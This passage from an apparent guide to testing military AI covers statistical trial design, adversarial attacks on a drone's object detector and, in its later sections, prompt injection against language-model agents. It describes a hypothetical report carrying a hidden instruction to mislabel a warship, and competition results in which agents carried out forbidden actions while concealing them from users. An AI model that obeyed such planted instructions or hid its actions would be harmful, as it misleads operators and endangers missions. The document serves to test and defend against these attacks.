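*Sequential testing* lets the programme stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In Wald's sequential test, testers keep a running score. Suppose they treat the ordinary success rate as known to be 0.90 and ask whether the rate under attack is 0.90 or 0.70. Each failed mission adds ln(0.30/0.10) = 1.10 to the score, and each success adds ln(0.70/0.90) = −0.25. With the same 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the testers stop and conclude that the attack works if the score reaches 2.77, or that it does not if the score falls to −1.56.

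Three failures or seven successes in a row would end the test. If either of the two rates is correct, the test takes roughly 15 attacked missions on average, compared with 25 for a fixed-length test of the same question. This reduction depends on the assumed ordinary rate. If that rate were actually 0.85, testers would blame the attack for failures that would have happened without it.

Testers have to write the stopping rule into the plan before the trial. If they apply an ordinary 5% test five times as the data come in and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. A programme may also want a minimum number of missions, since a test that stops after three failures provides little information about how crews respond.

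*Simulation* is the cheapest source of missions, but its results are the hardest to interpret. With 400 simulated missions in each condition, the programme could estimate the difference to within about 0.05, but this precision applies only to the simulator. OPTEVFOR distinguishes between using simulation to supplement a live cyber test, for example to rehearse an attack safely, and to replace one. It considers replacement a significant risk, partly because it is very difficult to get authentic responses from operators in a laboratory. A weakness found only in the laboratory can also delay the adversarial assessment, because the team has to check it again on real equipment first.

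For the drone, the simulator can help choose the conditions, as it did for the range trials. The programme can then use its live missions to test what the simulator cannot predict, mainly what the operator does next.

### Free exploration and scripted repetition

Statisticians and red teams have conflicting requirements for the same flights. The statistician fixes the conditions in advance, assigns them at random and repeats them unchanged, because the sample-size calculation is valid only if this is done. The attackers want to change the attack pattern after every flight. If they must follow the trial plan, the trial measures an attack that they might have improved on the first afternoon. If they change the attack on every mission, the testers get only one result for each of dozens of attacks.

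Testers can also mistake chance failures for the effect of an attack if they count exploratory flights as evidence. Suppose the red team tries 20 patterns on five missions each, none of the patterns has any effect, and the unit has a 0.90 chance of success on every mission. The chance that a particular pattern coincides with two or more failures is about 8%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 82%. The team would then probably report a pattern that "cut mission success to 0.60 or less" although it did nothing. The remedy is to test the chosen pattern again on new missions.

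A workable plan separates the two activities. The missions in this example assume that the programme repeats a single attack.

| Part of the trial | Attacked missions | Rules | Use of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free exploration | 20 | The red team changes its attack as it likes, within agreed limits on access, time and safety | To find attacks and record the effort they take |
| Scripted repetition | 38, mixed at random with 114 ordinary missions | Fresh crews, and no changes to the attack | To estimate the mission effect |
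| Final free play | 10 | The red team may adapt to what the crews have learned | To look for new failures, outside the main estimate |

The red team stops changing the attack after exploration and before repetition. It writes down the pattern, the position of the truck, the timing and anything else that might matter, and has someone outside the team reproduce the attack. The plan can specify when this happens and who approves it.

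Freezing the attack makes the trial less realistic, because a real enemy would continue to adapt. The estimate from the 38 missions therefore applies only to that attack, and a better one could do more harm. Crews may also learn to recognise the attack, so testers should check whether crews succeed more often as the trial goes on. The final free play lets the red team respond. A second attack would need its own scripted missions but could share the ordinary ones.

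A DARPA trial with US Marines is a good argument for leaving room for free play. Paul Scharre describes it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), drawing on an account by Phil Root, a DARPA official. For six days, Marines walked around in front of a robot while engineers improved its ability to detect people. On the seventh day, the engineers parked the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to approach from 300 metres away and touch it undetected.

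All eight Marines evaded detection. Two somersaulted the whole way, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked disguised as a tree, covered in fir branches. These methods worked because the system had learned to recognize people by how they look when walking. The Marines needed no access to the model and no knowledge of machine learning.

The story is an anecdote about a system still in development, and Scharre's account is second-hand. If the eight attempts were independent, eight successes would imply an evasion rate of at least 69% with 95% confidence, but the Marines who shared a box did not make independent attempts. A human watching the video would probably also have noticed a cardboard box crossing a traffic circle. Still, a planner would probably not have included somersaults in a script of representative threats. The Marines found the trick because the engineers gave them a goal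 and let them choose the method. The drone programme can likewise give a few soldiers a truck, some netting and an afternoon to find their own ways to fool the system, alongside the specialists' attacks with printed patterns.

### Measuring the crew's response

The trial should record what the crew does as well as whether the mission succeeds, because two units' success rates can both fall from 0.90 to 0.70 for different reasons. One crew may never notice that anything is wrong, so it needs a way to recognise the attack. The other may notice at once but run out of time searching by eye, so it needs a faster procedure.

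Testers measure whether crews notice an attack by counting how often they report something suspicious and timing how long they take to report it. They need the same count from ordinary missions for comparison. Suppose crews report a problem on 19 of 38 attacked missions (50%). If they also report one on 6 of 114 ordinary missions (5%), they are clearly noticing something. If they report one on 57 of the 114 ordinary missions (50%), their reports are not evidence of an attack.

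Testers should also distinguish between detecting a problem and identifying its cause. An operator may notice that the screen has been empty for ten minutes over a busy road, but conclude that the camera is faulty. The operator might then turn back for repairs, which would help the enemy just as much.

The crew *overrides* the system when it reports a truck that the detector missed, or rejects a detection. Testers know where the trucks really were, so they can score each decision against the truth:

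- the share of missed trucks that the operator finds without the detector
- the share of false detections that the operator rejects
- the share of correct detections that the operator rejects by mistake

Without the last measure, the results could be misleading, because an operator who does very well against decoys by rejecting nearly everything will perform very badly on an ordinary day.

*Loss of trust* can outlast the attack. After a mission full of decoys, an operator may start double-checking every detection. To measure this, testers compare ordinary missions that follow an attacked mission with those that follow an ordinary one, which is possible because the missions run in random order. The comparison also shows whether the attacks are worsening results in ordinary missions, which would make the mission effect look smaller than it is.

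Mission success is too coarse a measure for small changes in trust, because detecting a fall in the success rate from 0.90 to 0.84 would take about 490 missions in each condition. Each mission contains many detections, so testers can measure how many seconds the operator spends on each one and how often the operator accepts one without zooming in. A short questionnaire can add the operator's own view. The crew should answer the same questions after every mission, since a special form after attacked missions would reveal which ones they were. For the same reason, the testers should explain the attacks only after the crew's last scored flight.

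Too little suspicion is as harmful as too much. A crew that still accepts an empty screen after the detector has missed several trucks trusts the system more than it deserves. Testers can look for this by comparing how often crews search by eye on attacked and ordinary missions. If the rates are the same, the attack has deceived the crews as well as the detector.

### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA designed the SABER programme to develop this kind of trial. The programme aims to build an AI red team that can serve as a model for others. The team would combine physical, electronic and cyber methods with attacks on AI, and test complete systems in the settings where troops would use them. DARPA says this is needed because earlier tests of attacks on AI took place in relatively well-controlled conditions, and the risks to AI systems on a battlefield remain largely unknown.

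Bastian's plan of March 2025 included two nine-month exercises. In the first, a self-driving ground vehicle must cross difficult terrain while the red team interferes with its perception. The main measure is a mission effect, the vehicle's average speed, so an attack that introduces errors into the vehicle's map counts only to the extent that it slows the vehicle down. In the second, a drone must complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control, and the measure is how often it succeeds.

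The red team has to deal with more than one sensor. The ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar, and the drone has a colour and a thermal camera, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). DARPA also planned to give the team different amounts of information about each system, to find out how much access matters. The programme covers ordinary cyberattacks only if they affect the AI.

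Each exercise has four scored experiments, at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, with time between them for the red team to develop its methods. This schedule resembles the split between exploration and scripted repetition. The first experiment sets a baseline for the red team's effectiveness score, R, which rises with the damage done and falls with the time and cost of the attack. The targets for the next three experiments are 10%, 20% and 40% above that baseline.

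The targets do not directly test SABER's hypothesis that a team with its tools will assess systems better than a team without them, because they compare the red team with its own first attempt. Practice on the same vehicle could raise the score even if the new tools added nothing, and only a comparison team could separate the two effects. The slides also list the drone's mission *failure* rate as the measure of performance under attack. Taken literally, this would give a more damaging attack a lower score, so a programme that borrows the formula should use the success rate both with and without the attack.

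The public record up to October 2026 consists mainly of plans and contracts. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that BAE Systems had received $3.9 million to develop techniques and tools for assessing AI-enabled battlefield systems. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes taking part in field tests. No results from either exercise appear to be public. The plan allowed 24 months for the whole programme, so if that period began with these contracts, the first exercise would probably still be under way.

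Bastian also wrote that, in 2025, DoD had no proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams and no testing ground where they could combine cyber, physical and digital attacks. Money for tools will not fill these gaps by itself. Until they are filled, a programme like the drone detector's has to arrange its own test range, agree on its own standard for the red team, and treat its first trial partly as a test of the method.

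## Testing language models and agents

An enemy in the field can influence the drone's detector only through the scene in front of its camera, whereas a *language model*, which takes in and produces text, can be influenced by any text that reaches it. An *agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as a database search or a radar query, with software that lets it choose one step after another until it finishes a task. DoD's manual on AI testing excludes generative AI, so a programme that buys an agent has to design most of its tests of the model.

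Armed forces are already buying agents for command and control, the work of directing forces towards a mission. The US Department of War launched Agent Network in June 2026 to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) starts from this launch and examines how much confidence existing test methods can justify.

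### Hostile instructions in ordinary documents

*Prompt injection* is an attack that uses text to make a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system. In an indirect injection, the attacker places them in an e-mail, report or web page that the agent will read. Indirect injection is usually the greater concern for a military system, because an enemy seldom has direct access to the system but can often insert text into material it processes.

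Testers of conventional software list the inputs and check that each has the right format and falls within the permitted range. Richard and colleagues point out that a document can pass these checks and still be unsafe for an agent, since the model may treat part of its content as a command. For example, a valid report can contain a hostile instruction in its remarks field. The attack arrives through the same input as ordinary reports, so a programme cannot close that input without also stopping the agent from reading them. Out-of-distribution tests don't cover this danger either, because they use misspelt reports, poor scans and unfamiliar abbreviations, which contain no hostile instructions.

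### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues screened 26 public documents, mostly from US, UK and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 test practices. They asked what each practice assumes about the system under test, and also interviewed about a dozen experts. The researchers identified eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them.

| What established tests assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
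|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent constructs new actions as it works, and two similar actions can have very different consequences |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent decides which sources to query |
| The connected tools and platforms are known before fielding | The set of tools and further agents can grow afterwards |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step depends on earlier steps, and memory can carry over between trials |
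| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Stored memory alters behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of components predict how the assembled system behaves | Agents exchange free text, and individually sound outputs can contradict each other |
| An operator can understand the system and intervene in time | The agent's reasoning is hard to follow, and it may act faster than anyone can check |

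If an agent takes 50 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets all 50 right in about 61% of runs, assuming that errors are independent. Real errors are not independent, because the agent may notice a mistake and correct it, or may build the next ten steps on it. Testers have to judge the whole sequence of steps, because an agent can take an unauthorised action and still give an acceptable final answer.

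The study analyses documents and includes no tests of an agent. It infers the strain on each assumption from descriptions of the methods and of agents, and it acknowledges that classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps. Its evidence supports the conclusion that a programme can follow every publicly documented step and still lack a good reason to believe that the fielded agent will behave like the tested one.

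### Narrower claims that testing could support

Richard and colleagues replace the broad claim that a system works with ten narrower claims that a programme could support in an assurance case if the methods mature. They don't conclude that agents are untestable.

Three of the claims concern what testers can specify beforehand. A programme can limit the agent to a particular role under stated conditions, check that testers can recognise an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks right, and have software compare high-consequence actions with fixed rules before the agent carries them out. The software check is especially useful against prompt injection. If a rule requires an officer's approval to remove a ship from the display, the software can block an unapproved removal whatever the model has read. However, the software can enforce only precise rules, and "give the commander a fair account"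 is too vague.

Testers should also be able to distinguish a real change in an agent's behaviour over time from normal variation between runs, trace the change to its cause, and correct it everywhere in time for the mission. They can measure normal variation by running the agent repeatedly from the same saved memory. To trace a cause, they can alter one item in the memory while keeping the tools and surroundings constant. Correction is harder, because withdrawing a false report does not remove the conclusions that the agent has already drawn from it and perhaps passed to other agents.

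The remaining four apply to groups of agents. The programme would have to measure how far the group's behaviour differs from what tests of its individual members predicted, observe the messages between agents, trace failures to their origin, and detect capabilities or goals that appear only in the group. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment shows that testing the security of two models separately is insufficient, but because the attacker chose the combination deliberately, the 43% figure does not predict how often a military system would fail.

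None of the ten claims covers the operator's ability to supervise the agent. The researchers leave that for later work, partly because testers must measure how a system normally behaves before they can judge whether an operator trusts it appropriately.

### A ship-tracking agent under both kinds of test

In one of the study's hypothetical scenarios, a group of warships shares a display of the ships, aircraft and submarines around them. An agent maintains the display by combining data from radar, airborne surveillance and acoustic sensors with allied reports. When it finds a gap, it chooses which platforms to query, and it carries the display over from one watch to the next. The test and figures below are invented to show how a programme might examine this scenario.

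Suppose the testers know the true position and identity of 50 vessels, and the agent must show at least 45 of them correctly. In ordinary runs, it shows an average of 48 correctly. The red team then plants an allied report containing a hidden instruction to label one missile ship as a merchant vessel. When the attack works, the agent still shows 47 vessels correctly and passes. An attack test would record that the enemy had disguised the ship it chose, which a performance test would count only as a small loss of accuracy.

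| Stage | What the performance test records | What the attack test records |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Whether the agent queries platforms that can fill the gap | How often it opens the hostile report, and whether it stops querying sources that would contradict it |
| Building the picture | How many vessels are correct, and how old the information is | What happens to the missile ship |
| Reporting to the officer | Whether the summary is accurate and easy to use | Whether the summary reveals that the agent followed an outside instruction |
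| Changing the watch | Whether the next officer receives a current picture | Whether the false label survives after testers remove the report |
| Acting on the picture | How quickly and how well the officer decides | Whether the officer notices the deception, and the mission effect |

Because the agent chooses its own sources, it may never open the hostile report. Suppose the agent opens the report in 12 of 40 attacked runs and follows its instruction in 6 of those. The attack then succeeds in 15% of all runs, but in 50% of those in which the agent reads the report. The 15% figure applies to an enemy who can plant one report among many, while an enemy who controlled the whole allied feed could come closer to 50%. With only 12 readings, chance could move the 50% figure by about 28 percentage points either way, so the team also needs runs in which the agent always receives the report.

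The agent's choice of sources can also mislead testers who compare conditions. In a storm, the agent might rely more on allied reports because the radar picture is poor, and so read the hostile one more often. Testers could then conclude that bad weather makes the model more likely to obey an attacker, even if its response to the report had not changed. They could find the real cause by logging every source the agent opens.

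The two kinds of test also handle the agent's memory differently. In Richard and colleagues' version of the scenario, the agent passes its inferences to the next watch together with its observations, without marking which is which. The relieving officer could receive the label "merchant vessel" with no sign that it rests on a single report. To measure the effect, the red team can remove the report after the first watch, let the agent continue for two more watches, and compare the result with a run that started from the same saved memory but was not attacked. Performance testers need to restore that saved memory before each of their trials, or the effects of one attack will contaminate later results.

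Testers must also prevent the agent from reaching real ships or networks during the test. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes. Anthropic's disclosure concerned real-world incidents during cyber evaluations.

### What public competitions have found

The best public evidence on prompt injection comes from competitions that pay people to attack agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest, held in March and April 2025. Participants competed for $171,800 by trying to make agents leak confidential information, adopt conflicting goals, produce prohibited content or take forbidden actions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer competition that covered only indirect attacks. In most of its scenarios, an attack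 counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, as an added condition, gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Reported success rates | 5.7% for direct attacks, 27.1% for indirect | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |

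Participants defeated every model in both competitions. In the 2025 event, they did so for every type of forbidden behaviour, and a selection of the best attacks made most models violate nearly all the policies within ten tries. The models differed more in the newer event, where attackers succeeded at least once in all 37 scored scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro but in only 13 against Claude Opus 4.5.

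The rates in the table's last row are not comparable. Dividing successes by attempts gives about 3% for each competition. Zou and colleagues report an average of 12.7%, apparently because they divide by user sessions, which can contain several attempts. The concealment condition also lowers the newer figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those met the other criteria, so its published rate is 8.5%. The 16% may be the more relevant number, because a navy would care about the missile ship's false label even if the agent mentioned it in the summary.

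An enemy who can send hundreds of messages to a headquarters does not need a high success rate. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the lowest rate, an attacker would need 139 attempts for an even chance of at least one success and 598 for a 95% chance. At 8.5%, 34 attempts would give a 95% chance. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures and some scenarios are much harder than others.

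Other features of the newer competition made attacks easier than they would be in the field. Participants saw the conversation leading up to the attack, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could count on the agent reading their text. In the ship example, this would mean that the agent always opens the hostile report. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against treating them as measures of security in real use. They did not study attacks over several turns, in which an enemy could adapt to the agent's replies.

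In the researchers' follow-up tests, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A red team without access to the military model should therefore practise on the most resistant substitute it can get. Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten, so a single attempt is weak evidence of how reliable an attack is.

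*INFUSE*, a set of tests published in October 2026, measures task performance and resistance to injection together. The paper reports that attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average according to a language model judge, and in 15.4% according to a fixed set of checks. The attacks also reduced the agents' success at their legitimate tasks. A military programme could use the same design to find out whether an agent that ignores a hostile instruction still finishes its work.

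The gap between the two INFUSE figures shows that the scoring method matters too. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, while leaving its actions the same, raised a model judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. For the ship-tracking agent, testers can avoid much of this problem by scoring the attack from the record of tool calls and the final display. They can still use a model judge to sort long logs, after checking a sample of its verdicts by hand.

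### Whether more capable models resisted better

More capable models did not reliably resist attacks better. Zou and colleagues found some tendency in that direction, but with many exceptions. GPT-4.5, for example, was far larger than GPT-4o and scored higher on tests of ability, but its resistance did not improve proportionately. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks tended to succeed less often against models that scored higher on a test of difficult science questions, but the correlation (−0.31) was not statistically significant (p = 0.3).

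With only 13 models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the competition could easily have missed a moderate relationship between capability and attack success. Its results do show that the developer matters a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same science score, about 85%, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the success rate fell from 1.3% for the smallest model to 0.5% for the most capable.

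The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped to analyse the newer competition, draws a similar conclusion in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Models differ enough to inform a buyer's choice, but the buyer has to measure the differences. Developers have since replaced many of the models in these competitions, so a programme choosing an agent now needs results for the version it intends to buy.

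### The Pentagon's request for one test harness

Little is public about how DoD tests the general-purpose models it buys. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded four contracts for foundation models, the large models that chatbots and agents run on. The announcement of Agent Network promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but public sources do not describe the tests.

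In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an *evaluation harness*, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026). An evaluation harness is software that connects to any supplier's AI system, runs standard tests and reports the scores. The harness for this project, named MYSTIC DEPOT, has to work on unclassified and classified networks, including those with no outside connection, and should keep testing new models as they appear.

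The request combines several kinds of test that programmes often run separately:

- **Mission benchmarks** break a military task into parts that testers can measure. ExecutiveGov reports that suppliers must define clear scoring, set baselines with open models, and make the benchmarks hard to game.
- **Team trials** compare people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. The announcement requires evaluators to find out whether the combination achieves better mission outcomes than either part, as Peck reported for Military Times.
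- **Stress tests** imitate poor or interrupted networks under controlled conditions.
- **Automated red teaming** runs hostile prompts and known patterns of attack against the system.

Proposals were due on 24 March. No contract award appears to be public as of early October 2026, so it is unclear whether a usable version of the harness exists.

If the harness works, it would be useful for comparing suppliers and checking that a new version has kept the strengths of the old one. It would be less useful as a substitute for a skilled attacker, because developers can train their models on any fixed list of attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection, a company that publishes open models, trained on data that included prompt-injection tasks from Gray Swan, the firm that hosts the competitions. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but if a military harness used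 similar tasks, a high score might partly reflect practice on them. Government testers therefore need attacks that no supplier has seen.

The team trials would be more informative if testers combined them with the red teaming. Suppose, with invented figures, that officers complete 80% of their missions alone and 90% with an agent, but only 72% when the agent reads hostile documents. The agent helps on average as long as the enemy attacks fewer than about 56% of missions, but officers who knew they were under attack would do better to work alone. For a fair comparison, the officers working alone should receive the same documents, because people may also believe a forged report that gives a false location, though they are unlikely to obey an instruction addressed to a computer.

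### Commercial red teaming and defence standards

Someone has to decide what score on a test harness is good enough. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry's power, focus on this problem in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have adopted established terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but given them weaker meanings. They therefore hold that a developer's red-team exercise on a commercial model cannot replace the assurance that defence systems normally require.

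Khlaaf and Myers West start their reasoning from nuclear engineering. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, held that in a democracy experts should measure a risk and public institutions should decide how much of it is tolerable. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that public institutions have made no comparable decision about AI, and that companies have set their own thresholds instead, citing an arms race with China. They want military systems built on foundation models to meet the thresholds that already apply to other defence and safety-critical systems.

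They also reject average human performance as a safety threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. So if the harness's team trials show that officers work better with an agent, a decision-maker can conclude that the agent helps, but not that its worst failures are acceptable.

The argument makes a strong case that red teaming leaves out information needed to interpret its results. A success rate of 0.5% can't be judged safe or unsafe until someone has stated how much harm a successful attack would do and how often an enemy could try. It is less clear that existing thresholds would be enough to make that judgement. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail from past failures, but the frequency of prompt injection depends on what an enemy decides to do. Richard and colleagues' review also suggests that established test methods would need substantial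 changes before they could show that an agent meets any threshold. A programme therefore needs both the discipline of defence standards and new methods of attack, and a commercial red-team report can supply only some of those methods.

The case for fielding models quickly and testing them continuously rests on how fast they change. The Defense Innovation Unit wants evaluation to keep pace with new releases, and the department's 30-day adoption target rules out a year-long test. By the time such a test ended, the developer might also have replaced the approved model with a more secure one. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their selected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison somewhat favours the newer model because some of the attacks came from people who had been targeting the older one. Even so, a unit that had to keep the older model during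 a long approval might well have been easier to attack. Some evidence is also available only once a system is in use, such as how months of accumulated memory affect an agent.

In an interview that the AI Now Institute quotes, Khlaaf replies that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the four foundation-model contracts allow. She also cites the halving of the Pentagon's operational test office as a sign that adoption is moving faster than the checks on it. Continuous testing needs people to run it and act on the results. It can also miss the most important attacks, since the newer competition rewarded participants for leaving no trace in the agent's final answer.

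More testing can safely wait until after fielding if someone would notice a failure before it did lasting harm. If sailors also maintained a display by hand, a false label from the ship-tracking agent would make the two displays visibly disagree, and testers could learn from the error at little risk. If the agent's display were the only one, the officer might have nothing to compare it with, so the programme would need much stronger evidence that the agent could resist attack before the ships sailed.

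## Reporting the results, deciding on fielding and retesting

The official who decides whether to field a system has to weigh the results of the operational trial and the attacks together. The hypothetical drone detector is required to achieve a mission success of 0.80. It achieves 0.90 on ordinary missions but only 0.70 when the enemy uses a printed pattern.

### Why an average misleads

A programme office might average the detector's success rates of 0.90 without an attack and 0.70 under attack. If the enemy attacks a share q of missions, the average is 0.90(1 − q) + 0.70q, or 0.90 − 0.20q, which stays above the required 0.80 until q reaches one half. If intelligence staff expect attacks on 20% of missions, the average is 0.86, and the detector appears to meet the requirement comfortably.

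This calculation treats q as independent of the detector's performance, like the share of days with snow. But an enemy who learns that the pattern works will use it more often. If the enemy uses it on every mission, the average falls to 0.70.

The enemy also chooses which missions to attack. Suppose it uses the pattern only when it moves missile launchers, which happens on 20% of missions. The average stays at 0.86, but the unit fails on 30% of the missions that matter most. Some attacks may stay rare because they use up something scarce, such as an insider's access to the model file, but an enemy would probably save those for a decisive battle.

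A planner can still use the formula, with several values of q, to estimate how many flights a campaign will need, but should not use it to decide whether the detector passes.

### Three rules for the decision

For programmes on DoD's oversight list, the operational test agency and the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation analyse the data independently. The Director then reports on effectiveness, suitability and survivability together. A major programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until the Secretary of Defense and Congress have that report. The report does not have to be favourable, so a detector that fails under attack could still go into full production. Whether it does depends largely on how the decision-maker uses the two figures.

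One rule is to report both figures and leave the judgement to the official. This suits a system that the force needs urgently, or one whose requirement was written before anyone considered attacks on AI. The official also needs to know how well crews do without the detector. If crews searching by eye succeed on 0.60 of missions, a detector that gives them 0.70 under attack is still worth having, but if they succeed on 0.75 by eye, an attack can leave them worse off than if they had no detector. The risk is that an official under pressure to field the system may average the figures informally and give the attack little weight.

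A second rule sets a minimum for success under attack. It suits systems whose failures would be hard to reverse or whose crews have no other way to do the job. It also suits large purchases, because one successful attack pattern could work against every unit that has the detector. DoD Manual 5000.100 (2024), on test strategies, already requires a decision key that lists the criteria a system must meet before each acquisition decision. A programme can add the minimum to that key before the test attacks begin, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result.

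A minimum success rate means little unless the rule specifies the attack it applies to. It also gives the programme a reason to prefer a weak red team, so someone outside the programme should choose the team. The rule must also account for chance. If the unit succeeds on 27 of 38 attacked missions, the estimated success rate is 0.71, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.83. The detector would meet a minimum of 0.65 if the rule used the estimate, but not if it used the lower end of that range.

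The third rule is to field the system with limits on its use. In its survivability manual, DoD (2024) asks testers to find the thresholds within which a system can operate "at a stated likelihood of success". Limits are suitable when a weakness depends on something the commander can observe and control. Suppose the pattern stops working when each camera pixel covers more than 4 cm of ground, and the detector can still find plain trucks when each pixel covers up to 6 cm. The force could then fly its drones at altitudes where each pixel covers between 4 and 6 cm. A ban on using the detector against patterned trucks would be useless, because the crew cannot tell when a pattern is present.

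Limits can also keep a system within the conditions that testers covered. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that black-box AI components perform unpredictably in untested scenarios. But a unit in trouble may ignore a limit that exists only on paper, so the drone's software should at least warn the operator when the drone leaves the permitted range.

A minimum of 0.80 under attack would rule out a detector for the drone that may still be better than none. The operator can also search by eye, so reporting both figures and setting limits seems more sensible. The case for a strict minimum would be much stronger if the drone attacked vehicles without an operator's decision.

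### An assurance case for the detector

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links test evidence to a stated claim about the fielded system. Richard and colleagues divide it into claims, evidence and an argument for why results from the test conditions should hold in the field. They wrote about agents and excluded conventional machine learning, but the same parts work for a detector. The results in this example are invented.

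| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | With version 4 of the detector and a trained crew, the unit succeeds on at least 80% of ordinary missions and at least 55% of missions against the printed pattern from the trial. A skilled intruder with a maintenance laptop cannot replace the model file within ten working days. |
| Evidence from operational testing | The unit succeeded on 103 of 114 ordinary missions. The independent test set covered 22 of 24 combinations of terrain, weather and camera. |
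| Evidence from adversarial testing | The unit succeeded on 27 of 38 attacked missions. Three specialists had designed the pattern in six weeks, with the trained parameters. Another team of three had the laptop, its password and the installation software for ten working days, and did not manage to replace the file. |
| Argument | Both trials used version 4, with the same equipment and typical crews, and mixed ordinary and attacked missions at random. The specialists knew more about the detector than the expected enemy would. |
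| Remaining doubt | A better pattern may exist. The training data may contain a hidden trigger. Nobody tested two of the 24 combinations, or a pattern and decoys together. |

The unit succeeded on 71% of its attacked missions, but the claim gives 55% because that is the lowest rate that fits the evidence reasonably well. The claim also names only one pattern, because a claim that the detector "resists camouflage" would need evidence about patterns that nobody has designed yet.

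Richard and colleagues are most concerned about cases in which the claims and the evidence look sound but nobody has examined the argument connecting them. For the detector, this could happen if the supplier compressed the model after the laboratory attacks so that it would fit the drone's processor. The laboratory results would then come from a different model than the one in the drone. DoD tells testers to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model in this way, and the argument has to include a statement that they did.

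The finding about the model file shows why a report should say more than "no successful attack". That phrase could mean that three skilled people spent ten days with the password, or that one tester tried a few common passwords in an afternoon. The ten-day test would be useful evidence that the system can resist a determined intruder, while the afternoon's test would be hardly any evidence of this. The finding itself should therefore state the attackers' access, effort and time, because decision-makers often receive a summary without its annexes.

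DoD's reporting rules for cyber tests already cover most of this. They also call for reporting the attackers' level of privilege and how the results were affected by any step that testers granted without carrying it out. The drone programme can use the same form for attacks on the model by adding the number of queries, the patterns tried and the defences the team adapted to.

An assurance case can become a collection of favourable evidence if the programme office writes it alone. The red team can help prevent this by writing the entry on remaining doubt, and the operational test agency can help by checking the argument. Richard and colleagues also recommend naming an owner for any remaining doubt and setting conditions under which the evidence expires. For example, the head of the red team might own the doubt about better patterns, and the evidence might expire after 12 months or when the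 enemy captures a drone, whichever comes first.

### Weaknesses that developers cannot patch

Retraining may only move a detector's weakness to a different pattern. If hardening fails, or lowers ordinary accuracy too much, the programme has four options.

It can *change tactics*. The crew might fly a second pass from another direction over any busy road where the detector finds nothing. Suppose this raises success under attack from 0.70 to 0.80 but lowers ordinary success from 0.90 to 0.87, because some crews run out of time. The unit would then meet the requirement in both cases, but it would fail three more of every 100 ordinary missions. DoD allows testers to count a unit's ability to adapt to an attack, and so prevent a repeat, as part of recoverability, so they can count the new procedure in the unit's favor.

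It can *add a sensor* if attacks on the combined system show that the second sensor helps. Adding one takes longer and costs more than a new procedure, and the new sensor has its own weaknesses.

It can *restrict the mission*. Headquarters might use the detector to find trucks but never to declare an area empty. An enemy who hides a truck from the detector then gains less, because nobody treats a lack of detections as proof that the area is empty. The restriction would not help against decoys, which work by producing false detections.

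Finally, it can *accept the risk by name*. A named official signs a statement that describes the weakness, the conditions in which it appears, its effect on the mission, the reason for accepting it and the date the acceptance ends. That official should be the person responsible for the missions that might fail, rather than a programme manager, who has a schedule to keep and would not bear most of the consequences.

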